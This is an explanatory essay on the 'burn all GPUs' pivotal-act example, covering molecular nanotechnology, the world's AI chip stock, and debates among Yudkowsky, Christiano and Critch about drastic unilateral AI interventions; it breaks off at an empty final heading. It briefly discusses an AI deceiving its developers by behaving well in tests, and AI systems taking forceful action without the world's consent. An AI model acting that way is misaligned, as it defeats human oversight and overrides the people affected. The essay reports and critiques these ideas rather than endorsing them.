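# Molecular nanotechnology as a way to disable the world's GPUs, and when it could exist

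## The basic ideas of molecular nanotechnology and AI hardware

Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence sometimes imagine molecule-sized machines that copy themselves, spread across the world and wreck every GPU, the kind of chip companies use to train and run AI models. This would prevent anyone from building a more powerful and perhaps uncontrollable AI, at least until someone made new chips. Nothing close to such machines exists, and scientists disagree about whether anyone could ever build them.

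The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the scenario well known in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he gave "burn all GPUs" as an example of a pivotal act, a single act that decisively changes the situation, in this case by preventing anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. He does not advocate doing it. The example connects molecular nanotechnology, a manufacturing technology that engineers have discussed since the 1980s but have not built, with the otherwise largely unrelated industry that supplies AI with computing power.

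### What "nanotechnology" usually means

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a strand of DNA is about 2.5 nanometres wide. *About Nanotechnology*, from the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, gives the usual definition of nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at dimensions between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres, where materials can behave in unusual ways. Some substances are stronger at that scale than in bulk, while others conduct electricity better, reflect light differently or react more readily. Carbon nanotubes count as nanotechnology under this definition, and the zinc oxide particles in transparent sunscreen can too.

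Computer chips, including GPUs, are also products of nanotechnology in the ordinary sense, though not of the kind in the scenario. Manufacturers project patterns of light onto silicon and etch material away, and they also grow films that can be as thin as a single layer of atoms. Contrary Research's *The Prospects of Molecular Manufacturing* (2023), an essay from an investment firm's research arm, points out that neither method puts a chosen atom in a chosen place, because etching carves an existing block and film growth covers a surface with atoms in bulk.

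### Molecular nanotechnology and its vocabulary

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed use of molecule-sized machines to build products, including more machines, with control over where each atom goes. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler did the most to develop the idea. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, an updated edition of his 1986 book, Drexler (2006) classes both chipping flint for a stone axe and making computer chips as "bulk technology" because they move atoms in huge groups, whereas molecular technology would handle atoms individually.

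The central operation is mechanosynthesis, which means making or breaking chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules. Chemists normally mix substances in a liquid and let heat knock the molecules together, without controlling individual collisions. Drexler gives the example of a rounded molecule with a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface. A chemist who wants to replace one particular hydrogen will seldom manage it by mixing, since a drifting molecule can react at many similar sites. A machine that held the large molecule still and brought a small reactive one to the right spot would select the site by position alone. It could then repeat this at other sites to build a structure bond by bond.

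This takes a precision of about 0.1 nanometres, according to Drexler's *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*. For comparison, neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart. The machines would carry small molecules, and ordinary chemical reactions would join them. Drexler rejects the picture, often shown in popular accounts, of tiny fingers picking up loose atoms.

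Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is the large-scale production of objects with an atomic structure specified in advance. Drexler and Pamlin (2013), in *Nano-solutions for the 21st century*, call a product atomically precise if every defect-free copy has an identical arrangement of atoms. Many ordinary drug molecules meet this definition, but nobody can make an object of everyday size to the same standard from a data file. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), similarly counts carbon nanotubes and folded DNA structures as nanotechnology but not as APM, because neither provides a programmable way to manufacture large objects.

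The machine that would do the manufacturing is the nanofactory, a proposed fixed installation in which many molecular devices work together to build larger products. Drexler described it to Open Philanthropy as desktop-sized or larger. Simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon would go in at one end. Arrays of tiny devices would bind these molecules and guide them into place to form small components, and bigger devices would join the components into bigger ones. Speed would come from smallness, since a part that has only a few nanometres to travel can repeat its motion very often, and a great many such parts fit into a small space. Many of the designs assume diamondoid, which in this literature means stiff, diamond-like carbon structures. (Chemists use the word more narrowly, for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons.)

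People often use "molecular nanotechnology" and "APM" interchangeably, and the two ideas overlap, but Open Philanthropy distinguished them. It associated "molecular nanotechnology", the older term, with small, mobile "assemblers" that could build nearly anything the laws of nature permit. APM is more modest and more carefully defined. It involves a limited range of materials and no universal assembler, and Drexler considers it the better supported of the two.

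The difference between a nanofactory and a free-living replicator matters for the GPU scenario. A replicator is a machine that makes copies of itself. A nanofactory could be one if it can build a second nanofactory, but it would stay where its owner put it and use supplies that its owner delivered. The machines in Yudkowsky's example would have to operate in the open and find their targets there. If they also copied themselves outside any factory, from materials they found, they would be free-living replicators. Showing that APM works would not settle whether free-living replicators are possible. Open Philanthropy thought such machines would have to be designed deliberately and was highly uncertain whether anyone could make them at all.

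### How the idea developed

Histories of molecular nanotechnology usually begin with a lecture that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at the California Institute of Technology on 29 December 1959. The published text, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960), is mostly about miniaturisation. Feynman wanted to write the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin and to shrink computers, which then filled rooms. He suggested making remote-controlled hands at a quarter of normal size, which would build hands at a sixteenth of normal size, and so on, with ten copies at each stage. He calculated that a billion lathes at 1/4000 scale would need less than 2 percent of the material in one full-sized lathe.

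Feynman asked only towards the end of the lecture whether people might eventually arrange individual atoms as they liked, within the limits of chemical stability. This seemed possible under the laws of physics, but the lecture gives no detailed method for doing it. Feynman added cheerfully that by the time physicists could do it, chemists would have learned to synthesise anything, "so that this will really be useless".

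Two decades later, Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, proposed a possible route while at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Feynman's approach was to have big machines build smaller ones, all the way down. Drexler argued that engineers could instead start with the molecular machines already in living cells. The paper matches familiar mechanical parts with biological ones. Collagen, the fibrous protein in skin and tendon, acts as a cable. The rotating base of a bacterium's tail is a motor, and the site where an enzyme binds its target works like a clamp. The ribosome, which reads genetic instructions and assembles the corresponding protein, comes close to a programmable production line.

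Under the plan, engineers would next learn to design proteins that fold into predictable shapes. They would combine these proteins into devices that could hold and position reactive molecules, then use the devices to build a second generation of machinery from tougher materials. This machinery could work without water and at extreme temperatures.

An obvious objection in 1981 was that nobody could predict how a natural protein's chain would fold. Drexler answered that an engineer does not need to understand every protein, only to find some that fold predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids, each chosen from the 20 kinds that cells use, allows about 10^1300 different sequences. If only one in 10^700 folded predictably, 10^600 usable designs would remain. This shows that there are plenty of designs to find, but not how to find them, and the search turned out to be slow. Drexler now describes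 forty years of disappointing progress before AI made protein design practical, and says a long chain of further developments is still to come.

*Engines of Creation* introduced the idea to general readers in 1986. It described assemblers, machines that would bond atoms a few at a time into virtually any stable pattern and could make more assemblers. Drexler expected these developments to "sweep the world within ten to fifty years", or between 1996 and 2036. A technical book, *Nanosystems*, followed in 1992. It gave calculations of what such machinery might achieve and replaced the self-copying assemblers with factories. In 2006, Drexler wrote that there was "simply no need to build tiny self-replicating machines", but by then they had become common in films and video games, and in public fears about "gray goo" eating the planet.

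The meaning of "nanotechnology" was meanwhile changing. By Drexler's account, researchers who worked on fine particles, coatings and transistors found that interest in their work multiplied when they called it nanotechnology. When the United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, the organisers excluded molecular manufacturing, partly because stories about runaway "nanobots" embarrassed them. Drexler has since complained that the term "got hijacked". But according to the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that still promotes the atom-by-atom vision, Norio Taniguchi coined "nano-technology" in 1974 for semiconductor processes controlled to about a nanometre, which is much closer to today's usage than to Drexler's. Advocates of the more ambitious idea eventually added "molecular" to tell the two apart.

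Most of what governments now fund and companies sell as nanotechnology is not the technology in the GPU scenario. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative lists nanomedicine, nanoelectronics, water treatment and precision agriculture among its applications. Its *NNI Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* reports a request of $1.45 billion for 2026 and a total of nearly $47 billion since 2001, but these sums are not investment in nanofactories. Some of the wider field could still be useful for APM. Open Philanthropy named DNA nanotechnology and scanning probe microscopy as active areas that might help, but it found little academic work aimed explicitly at APM.

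Those two areas correspond to the two routes that people interested in APM usually discuss. On the hard path, researchers position atoms with scanning probes such as the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which images and moves single atoms using a tiny current between a probe and a surface. On the soft path, they start with designed proteins and DNA, which fold and join up by themselves in water, and hope to use these to build stiffer machinery later.

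### GPUs and why AI needs so many of them

Engineers developed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images on screens, which involves doing the same simple arithmetic for millions of pixels. An ordinary processor has relatively few powerful cores that can switch quickly between varied tasks, while a GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out the same operation on different numbers at once.

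Modern AI needs this kind of arithmetic. A neural network consists largely of a huge collection of numbers called weights, and running it means repeatedly multiplying tables of weights by tables of other numbers. To train a language model, the computer also has the network predict each next word in a passage of text and measures the error. It then works out how a small change in each weight would have reduced that error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. Several companies make chips specifically for this work, including Google with its TPUs and Amazon with its Trainium line. In discussions of "burning all GPUs", the term "GPUs" includes these chips and any other specialised chip that developers use in quantity to train or run AI models.

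A single chip is too slow to train a large AI model. Training a large model of the mid-2020s takes roughly 10^25 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need 10^10 seconds, or more than 300 years. Ten thousand such chips, each achieving 40 percent of that speed, would finish in about a month.

Memory is the other constraint. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes if each weight is stored in two bytes. Training requires storing several more numbers for each weight, which can bring the total to about 16 terabytes. A high-end GPU holds roughly 0.1 to 0.3 terabytes, so developers need about 50 to 160 of them just to hold one copy of the model in memory during training.

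The chips also have to communicate constantly. Engineers divide a copy of the model among the chips in each group and give each group a different share of the text. After every step the groups pool their corrections, so all copies of the model stay identical. Chips sit idle while they wait for data, so companies put thousands of GPUs in one building and connect them with very fast networks. Training across scattered machines over the internet is possible, but slower and harder at scale.

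This dependence suggests that someone could stop AI development by disabling the hardware. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but algorithms and finished models are information that anyone who has them can quickly copy and hide on a disk. Chips are physical objects, and the advanced ones are expensive, use a lot of electricity when thousands run together, and come from only a handful of companies that can manufacture them. Without these chips, people could not build large AI models, even though they would still know how.

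Yudkowsky draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same dependence. In *AGI Ruin*, he complains that "GPUs are everywhere" and that researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms, so developers with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power become able to build dangerous systems. He argues that restraint by all the leading companies would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. Nobody knows how many chips it would take to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Better algorithms reduce that number, so a stock of surviving chips that looked harmless one year might be enough a few years later.

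## Why destroying all GPUs became a standard example in AI safety

Yudkowsky uses the destruction of all GPUs to show how powerful an AI would have to be to protect the world from other AIs. He thinks nobody knows how to align a very powerful AI, which means making it reliably do what its developers intend. He uses the GPU example to explain why he thinks building weaker, safer AIs instead would not be enough.

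### What counts as a pivotal act

The term "pivotal act" comes from people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. *Pivotal act*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The time span is so long because a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might permanently wipe out humanity. By late 2021, researchers were using the term for good events that settle the outcome or make a good outcome much more likely.

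The article compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card ends the game. A card that changed the aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be very welcome but not pivotal, and one that slowed the dealing by 1 percent would be far from pivotal. Destroying every GPU would be an attempt to stop the dealing.

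The definition is deliberately strict because researchers have reasons to stretch it. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a researcher who takes a grant for AI safety and writes about self-driving lorries putting drivers out of work. The researcher could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each step is possible, but lorry drivers' jobs are only one of many influences on relations between countries. Curing cancer would not count either, since the danger from AI would remain the same.

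One event that would count is using an AI to copy fifty researchers' minds into computers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal. Each would get about 27 years of thinking time per calendar day. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would be working much faster than the rest of the world.

Many people have never seen this definition. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, an essay about misuse of the term, the term spread quickly after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021, and most people worked out its meaning from context. They often use it more narrowly, to mean forcibly stopping all rival AI projects. The GPU example probably encouraged this narrower use, because destroying all GPUs would stop those projects by force.

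### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

The argument begins with competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He offers no data for these figures, but the argument depends only on the number of capable developers continuing to grow.

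Yudkowsky thinks voluntary restraint short of a worldwide halt would only delay the danger, because chips are widespread and algorithms keep improving. He also doubts that the powerful developers would hold back, since some of their leaders have openly dismissed AI safety. His recurring example is Facebook AI Research, the laboratory of the company now called Meta.

Yudkowsky argues that if a careful developer builds only an AI too weak to hurt anyone, this does not prevent another company, such as Facebook, from destroying the world six months later. On this argument, someone who succeeds in aligning an AI must use it to stop everyone else from doing so while only one or a few developers have AGI. An action large enough to achieve this is called a pivotal act.

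He then argues that no "pivotal weak act" exists. Other AI developers do not want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the people who would try to stop them. If ordinary human effort were enough, people could stop them now without AI. If it takes an AI, that AI must be able to do things its makers could not work out themselves, and weakness alone would not make such an AI safe. Its developers would have to align it when it was already dangerous, and they could not learn from repeated failure. "You don't get 1000 failed tries at burning all GPUs," he writes, because people would notice.

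Yudkowsky says he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks current methods cannot achieve even that.

The weakest step in the argument is from "people cannot do this today" to "only a dangerously powerful AI could do it". Stopping AI development may be impossible today because governments do not yet believe in the danger, and a fairly modest AI might help change their minds. Yudkowsky's main evidence against this is that people have searched for a weak pivotal act and found none. But the searchers were a small community, and their strict definition excluded gradual contributions.

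The definition also excludes some drastic acts. One reader objected that launching nuclear weapons at every chip factory would take no superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that this would be "big" but not pivotal, since people would rebuild within a generation and better algorithms might work on older chips.

### How the example tests alignment proposals

Yudkowsky calls burning all GPUs "a mild overestimate" of the power a pivotal act would take. He says it has to be an overestimate because if it were the least powerful act that would work, it would be the correct thing to do, and he could no longer say that he does not advocate it.

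With the power level fixed, he asks anyone who has a method for making AI safe whether it could be used to align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He says many clever-sounding proposals fail at once, because the system they describe either could not do anything so powerful or, if it could, would not be easy to align.

Arbital discusses a proposal that fails because the AI could do too little. Developers seal an AI inside a computer and let it communicate only whether it has proved a theorem they chose beforehand. A simple program checks the proof and then discards it. The AI would have great difficulty harming anyone, but nobody has thought of a theorem whose proof would stop other developers from building a dangerous AI.

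Other methods might produce an AI that is strong enough, but developers could not train it to build nanotechnology by trial and error, because millions of failed attempts would be too expensive and possibly fatal. They could let it attempt millions of harmless tasks and correct it whenever it behaves badly, but they would have to hope that its good behaviour carries over to the dangerous task.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, thinks this misdescribes how AI will develop. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he expects AI systems to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine these skills in large projects, at first alongside many people. Their ability would rise gradually, and developers would never have to trust an AI to go straight from safe exercises to nanotechnology. He adds that work in almost every field is much easier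 to check than to produce, so people could examine an AI's proposals before acting on them.

Yudkowsky answers that many of the worst problems will not appear until an AI is already dangerous. An AI that has learned to deceive its developers, for example, could look well behaved in every earlier test. Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. If Christiano is right, the GPU test is still a fair way to ask whether a safe AI would be strong enough to matter, but it is a poor guide to how hard alignment will be.

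The test also assumes an AI that carries out a limited task and lets people correct it or switch it off. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* points this out and favours the more ambitious approach of having an AI learn human values. The essay still holds that an aligned AI would have to be capable enough to help defend the world against unaligned ones. It recommends replacing "pivotal act" with "AI defense system", a term that leaves open what form the defence would take.

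### Why the example uses nanotechnology

An AI could attack computing hardware in other ways, such as hacking. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he usually talks about nanotechnology because there is already "pretty detailed analysis" of what should be physically possible. The best-known such analysis is Drexler's *Nanosystems*. Yudkowsky treats these calculations as lower bounds. He reasons that if they show a molecular machine would work, a superintelligence could build at least that and might find something better. He considers the lower bounds sufficient for his argument, so he does not need to guess what the better thing would be.

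Specifying nanotechnology makes the example more concrete than an appeal to unknown future technology, but also makes it depend on calculations that some scientists reject. Some readers have taken "nanotech" as a stand-in for whatever powerful technology an AI might invent. On that reading, Yudkowsky's general argument could hold even if atomically precise manufacturing is impossible, though the GPU scenario would fail, at least in the form he describes.

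Yudkowsky has also given another reason for interest in nanotechnology: an AI might be able to work on it without thinking about people. He has suggested that developers would have a better chance, though still not a good one, with an AI that considered only nanotechnology and a single use for it. An alarm would go off if the AI thought about AI design, its programmers or any other minds. He was describing a simpler task than destroying GPUs, and chose not to name it. One sceptic asked how anyone could know that the technologies needed for a pivotal act can be designed without thinking about minds.

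### Yudkowsky's disclaimers

That unnamed task comes up repeatedly. In late 2021, in comments under a published debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky called melting all GPUs "an unrealistic pivotal act". He said that releasing machines across the whole Earth to find chips without harming people or vital infrastructure would be a huge alignment problem, much larger than the one posed by the easiest pivotal act he could think of. That easier act was also outside the Overton window, the range of policies that mainstream politics treats as acceptable.

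By his account, the example is about right in how much power it requires and how shocking people would find it. It is misleading about difficulty, because destroying all GPUs would be harder to do safely than the act he prefers. He also said he chose the example so that he could truthfully tell outraged people that he did not plan to do it.

One commenter asked whether this disclaimer had "reassured a single concerned person, ever". The commenter thought Yudkowsky was telling people not to worry about one act of war because he really favoured something similarly extreme. Another commenter replied that the disclaimer did reassure them, because it showed that the discussion was theoretical. The first commenter's complaint still seems largely right, because Yudkowsky disowns the destruction of GPUs but not the idea that a small group might have to use an AI to do something drastic without the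 world's consent.

Outsiders also cannot judge a pivotal act that its supporters will not describe. *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022) is an essay by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who opposes such plans. One commenter on the essay had never heard of a workable pivotal act. The commenter wrote that MIRI might have a good plan it considered too dangerous to publish, but that outsiders had to consider that MIRI might be deluding itself.

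Supporters have also described gentler options. One, similar to the example of the fifty researchers, is to use AGI to create fast-running copies of human minds, which would watch the world's AI projects and intervene only where necessary. This would avoid mass destruction of property. The usual objection is that AI would probably surpass human minds before any technology could run them at high speed.

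### Would planning such an act make things worse?

Critch objects more to the years of preparation than to the act itself. A laboratory planning to shut down its rivals by force would need staff who accepted hostility toward the rest of the world. Other institutions would not trust it, and as it grew, its own members would start to distrust one another. If it obtained a powerful technology, it would be under pressure to use it before anyone could interfere. Rival developers would hear about the plan from departing employees, fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and race harder to obtain such technology first.

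Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that an AGI laboratory should shut down the others by force. He agrees with them that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects continue, one will probably build an unsafe system. But he rejects the conclusion that the first successful laboratory should attack the rest, because it would probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reached AGI. It could show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and those outsiders could then help bring in regulation.

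He thinks humanity should have ways to disable computers in an emergency, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse without a nuclear explosion. But he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build and use them.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied with the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. The research had produced frightening results and there were plenty of ideas for regulating it, yet the world had not banned it. AI would be harder to ban, because its dangers are less obvious and there is far more money in it. He thought a group acting alone was many times more likely to succeed than an attempt to get all the major governments to act together, even after allowing for the hostility the group would provoke.

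Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act without counting the damage done by intending it. Wentworth said he had counted it, and that Critch had listed the problems of acting alone without comparing them with the problems of acting together. Wentworth's criticism is fair, but his own comparison is also a matter of judgement, since nobody in the exchange had a good way to estimate either probability.

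In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch tried to describe an alternative in which states and companies would each make part of a large change, so that no single actor had to impose it. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet became much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shut down any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded that this was less frightening. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary", because a vague proposal can easily sound milder than it is. Frankness is a better defence of the example than the claim that it reassures people. Critch's proposal spread the responsibility among many institutions, but its emitters would still destroy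 other people's computers.

Another participant in the discussion warned Critch against making pivotal acts taboo, because if humanity did turn out to need one, people would rush into it without years of open debate behind them. A sceptic replied that acts planned this way had perhaps a 2 to 5 percent chance of being the solution, and that the idea leads people to overlook small changes that add up. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether AI would change the world suddenly or gradually, and how likely disaster was if nobody acted. Someone who expects sudden change and near-certain disaster will see much more need for a single decisive act.

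### How governments would respond

Christiano also finds the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AI could reduce the danger in several ways, by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and taking up opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise have used to grow. No single step would need to be decisive. Under Arbital's definition, most of these would be ordinary contributions rather than pivotal acts, and Yudkowsky would say that people can keep building dangerous AI in the meantime. Christiano replies that enough contributions can make later AI systems much less dangerous.

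Christiano's political objection is that a laboratory would need overwhelming power to restrict the world's supply of powerful computers by force. It could use the same power to dictate anything else it liked, so existing states would correctly see the laboratory as a threat to their survival. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly and effectively they would respond. Christiano agrees that persuading countries not to build powerful AI would be very difficult, and that such efforts have often failed when the stakes were clearer. But he thinks persuasion is much more likely to work than Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's chances suggests.

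A commenter raised a similar problem with Yudkowsky in 2021, arguing that unless a major government backed the team that melted the GPUs, the nearest authority would arrest its members, seize their AI and force them to use it for something else. Yudkowsky largely agreed, saying he did not see how anyone would realistically get into a position to carry out such an act, even if the alignment problem were solved. The best he could suggest was that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, might make an emergency pact with the government of Singapore.

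The commenter doubted that a small country could withstand the pressure after destroying so much of other people's property. Yudkowsky replied that Singapore would be a less attractive target if its ally could "find and melt arbitrary objects". He had already said that machines able to destroy GPUs could probably destroy other things with little extra effort. This may answer the worry about Singapore, but it also confirms Christiano's objection, because the team would be safe from governments only if it could threaten them.

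Critics also object on ethical grounds that a handful of people should not decide the future for everyone else. Defenders of pivotal acts agree that a competent worldwide effort would be better, but say that none exists, so the decision will fall to whoever happens to be there when the time comes. That argument depends on the claim that international action is hopeless, yet Yudkowsky himself now puts his hopes in such action.

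### The argument in 2025 and 2026

MIRI once planned research towards a limited AGI that could perform a pivotal act. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) recounts that the institute acknowledged in December 2020 that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". It has since prioritised policy and public communication. In 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the prose persuasive but the central thesis unproven.

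Yudkowsky returned to the question of force in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he published in April 2026 after someone threw a petrol bomb at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He argues that attacks on people or companies are wrong and would also achieve nothing. If one company closed, others would buy the chips it would have bought, and stopping 5 percent of AI research would delay extinction only slightly. He thinks only a worldwide ban could work, so he campaigns for a treaty that would put the specialised chips under international supervision. States would enforce it, with military force if necessary, but the rules would be public so that everyone could predict the force and avoid it.

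Yudkowsky still thinks, as he did in 2022, that restraint by a few developers is useless and that control of the chips is what matters. But in *AGI Ruin* he mentioned a complete worldwide halt only as an exception, and now it is his plan. As grounds for hope, he cites the agreements that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, something many people in the 1940s thought would take a world dictatorship.

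The essay's practical case against violence would not apply to a successful worldwide destruction of GPUs, which would affect every developer at once. Its other standard would still apply, because a private group that secretly released nanomachines to do this would be using force that nobody could foresee or avoid. Yudkowsky now writes that only force "that has the shape of law" can solve the problem. One reader disputed the link he draws between law and the state, arguing that governments can also be capriciously violent.

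Nanotechnology has a smaller role in this version of the argument. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine armies of flying drones as an example of what a superintelligence could do. He adds that it could develop more dangerous technologies, but that they would take longer to explain.

Others now think delay would be useful. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group does not think anyone can prevent it forever, but it believes slower development would give the world time to prepare.

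## How complete and lasting the destruction would have to be

Destroying GPUs would delay AI only while the surviving and newly made chips were too few to matter, so almost every GPU would have to be destroyed. On a rough calculation, less than a thousandth of the world's AI chips could train a model like most of those Anthropic released in 2026. In the first half of that year, the industry sold that much computing power about every twelve hours.

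### The world's stock of AI chips

Most published figures on the number of AI chips come from the research group Epoch AI. According to its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025. Nvidia shipped about half of them, followed by Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei.

These chips vary a lot in power, so Epoch also counts them in "H100-equivalents", after the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains the conversion, which compares the chips' peak speeds in 8-bit (low-precision) operations per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

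By this measure, total sales rose from about 12 million in mid-2025 to about 20 million by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch's Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, which implies about 31 million by mid-2026. Companies have bought millions more since then. The computing power sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In August 2026, the journalists Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world was on course for about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028.

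Most of this hardware is in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the country's share of the computing power supplied since 2022 at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent, including chips that China makes itself. China's chips are weaker on average, so it has a larger share of the number of chips, 18 percent according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that summarised Epoch's data.

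Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google had about a quarter. But these companies rent much of their hardware to customers, and Google and Meta also use some of theirs to choose which adverts and posts people see.

The leading AI developers use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence laboratory and SpaceX's AI division that add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, when perhaps 16 million were running worldwide. If all the hardware these five developers used had disappeared, about 10 million H100-equivalents would have remained, which they could have tried to rent.

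### What the counts leave out

Destroying every GPU would mean destroying more chips than these totals include. Epoch counts only specialised AI chips from five designers, so it leaves out gaming cards, which are closely related to AI chips, and the ordinary processors in computers and phones. Its records begin in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that its figures also exclude unsold stock held by Nvidia and other sellers. However, Epoch does not subtract retired chips, though it thinks this makes little difference.

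Many of the chips in the count are not in a working data centre. Installation can take weeks or months, so Epoch AI estimates that 4 to 8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running.

People have also hidden some chips deliberately. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the country's total in two ways, by adding up every source of supply and by working back from what Chinese AI models would need. Both methods gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. ChinaTalk was confident in this figure only to within an order of magnitude.

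Machines that could recognise a chip when they reached it would not need an inventory, but their makers would have no reliable list for checking whether the machines had found every chip. An error of 1 percent in the mid-2026 total would be about 310,000 H100-equivalents, roughly ten times what a developer would need for a large training run.

### How few surviving chips would be enough

Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that it trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. That figure allows a rough estimate of how many surviving chips would be too many. The arithmetic is this report's own and is only illustrative.

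An H100 can in theory perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the specification that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses. Chips rarely reach their peak in a training run. Suppose each one sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or about a fifth of the peak. One chip would then need

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds,

or about 7,900 years. About 29,000 chips working together could finish in 100 days. That is 0.09 percent of a stock of 31 million, or roughly one chip in 1,100.

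| Size of training run | Time allowed | H100-equivalents needed | Share of mid-2026 stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 operations | 100 days | 145,000 | 0.5% |
| 10^26 operations | 100 days | 29,000 | 0.09% |
| 10^26 operations | 1 year | 7,900 | 0.03% |
| 10^25 operations | 100 days | 2,900 | 0.009% |
| 10^25 operations | 1 year | 790 | 0.003% |

The largest run in the table is about the size of xAI's Grok 4 run, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known. Even preventing another model on that scale would require destroying about 99.5 percent of the stock. A developer willing to wait a year could complete a 10^26-operation run with fewer than 8,000 chips.

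Better algorithms would further reduce the number of chips needed. If researchers found a way to get the same result with a tenth of the computation, they would need only as many chips as the runs of 10^25 operations. If the computation required halved every year, it would fall tenfold in a little over three years and about a thousandfold in ten. About 29 chips could then do the work in 100 days, although they might not have enough memory to train a very large model.

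Progress would probably be slower than that after most of the chips were destroyed, because researchers need chips to discover better algorithms. Epoch AI notes that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research computing on experiments rather than final training runs. A group with 29,000 surviving chips could repeat a known method but would struggle to test many new ones. This is the main reason to think that destroying somewhat less than 99.9 percent of chips could still cause a real delay.

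It also matters where the surviving chips are. Thousands of chips scattered among different owners would be hard to use together, but a single overlooked building could hold enough. Epoch AI records a data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s in June 2025, about ten times the 29,000 in the example. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of electricity to computing power, a site for 29,000 would draw about 32 megawatts, roughly as much as 25,000 American homes. An electricity company would notice such a customer, but many factories use as much.

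Nobody knows whether 10^26 operations is the right threshold. Developers have already trained models with that much computation without destroying the world, so a truly dangerous AI may take far more. It may also take less, with new algorithms. Finished models would survive on disks even if every GPU were destroyed, and the owner of a trillion-weight model could run a copy on perhaps 7 to 20 high-end chips. Destroying the hardware would do much more to prevent new models than to get rid of existing ones.

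### Rebuilding after a single loss

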